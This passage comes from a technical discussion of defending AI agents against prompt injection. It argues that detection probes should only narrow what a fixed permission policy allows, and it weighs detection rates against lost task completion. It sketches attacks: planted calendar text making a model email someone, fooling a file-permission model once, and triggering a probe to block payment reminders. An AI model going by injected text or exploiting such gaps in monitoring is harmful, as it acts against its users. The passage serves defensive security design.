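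Every call that runs is then one the policy permits, whatever the probe's score. Even an attacker with complete control of the probe could block legitimate work or pass calls that the policy allows anyway, but couldn't get a forbidden call to run.

Other systems have a similar asymmetry. According to *SoK* (2026), Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) passes its detectors' results to fixed rules, which then allow, review or block the call.

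In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the checks stopped all 152 injections that had succeeded against the ordinary agent, but they also lowered its task completion from 84.3% to 41.9%. Without the rule, a low probe score could release a blocked call. A probe that raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary tasks might then restore about 40 of the 42 lost percentage points. But if it detected 70% of attacks, about 46 of the 152 injections would succeed, and about 144 would succeed at the 5.3% detection rate of Gao's last-token monitor. These are rough estimates because they combine results from different models.

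In this example, the rule therefore lowers the task completion rate by up to 40 points. A loss this large explains the appeal of designs like *AgentBouncer* (2026), where a language model decides whether a coding agent needs access to a file and whether that access is safe. Nobody can list every file that a coding task will need, so this is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a policy. But the system keeps each decision for the rest of the run and can extend permission from one file to a whole folder, so an attacker might need to fool the model only once.

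A firm can recover some of the lost work without giving the probe this power. FIDES regained 8 points by hiding data from the model, and the office manager can confirm an address herself. The probe's false alarms then add to the work already lost to the policy. If they stopped 5% of the tasks that FIDES completes, its average completion rate would fall from 50.0% to 47.5%.

A designer can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose the policy requires approval for every payment, and the designer waives approval when the probe's score is low, to save the office manager some clicks. A low score now grants permission. The order of the checks also matters. Agenra uses up a permission before the tool runs, so the harness should get the probe's score before that happens. Otherwise, if the score blocked the call, an assistant permitted to send one email would lose that permission without sending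 anything.

Refusing a call can also do harm. An outsider who learned what text triggers the probe could put it in emails to stop the assistant from sending payment reminders. For actions that are dangerous to block, the probe should alert someone instead of refusing the call.

Under this rule, a probe improves security only by catching attacks that the policy permits. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the policy permitted at most 12 of 156 attacks, so a probe that caught 70% of them would have prevented about eight at most. But published tests mostly measure probes on attacks like Sinha's, in which text planted in a calendar makes the model email someone. A flow rule would stop many of those attacks, so a firm with good rules can't judge how much protection a probe would add from a high score on them.
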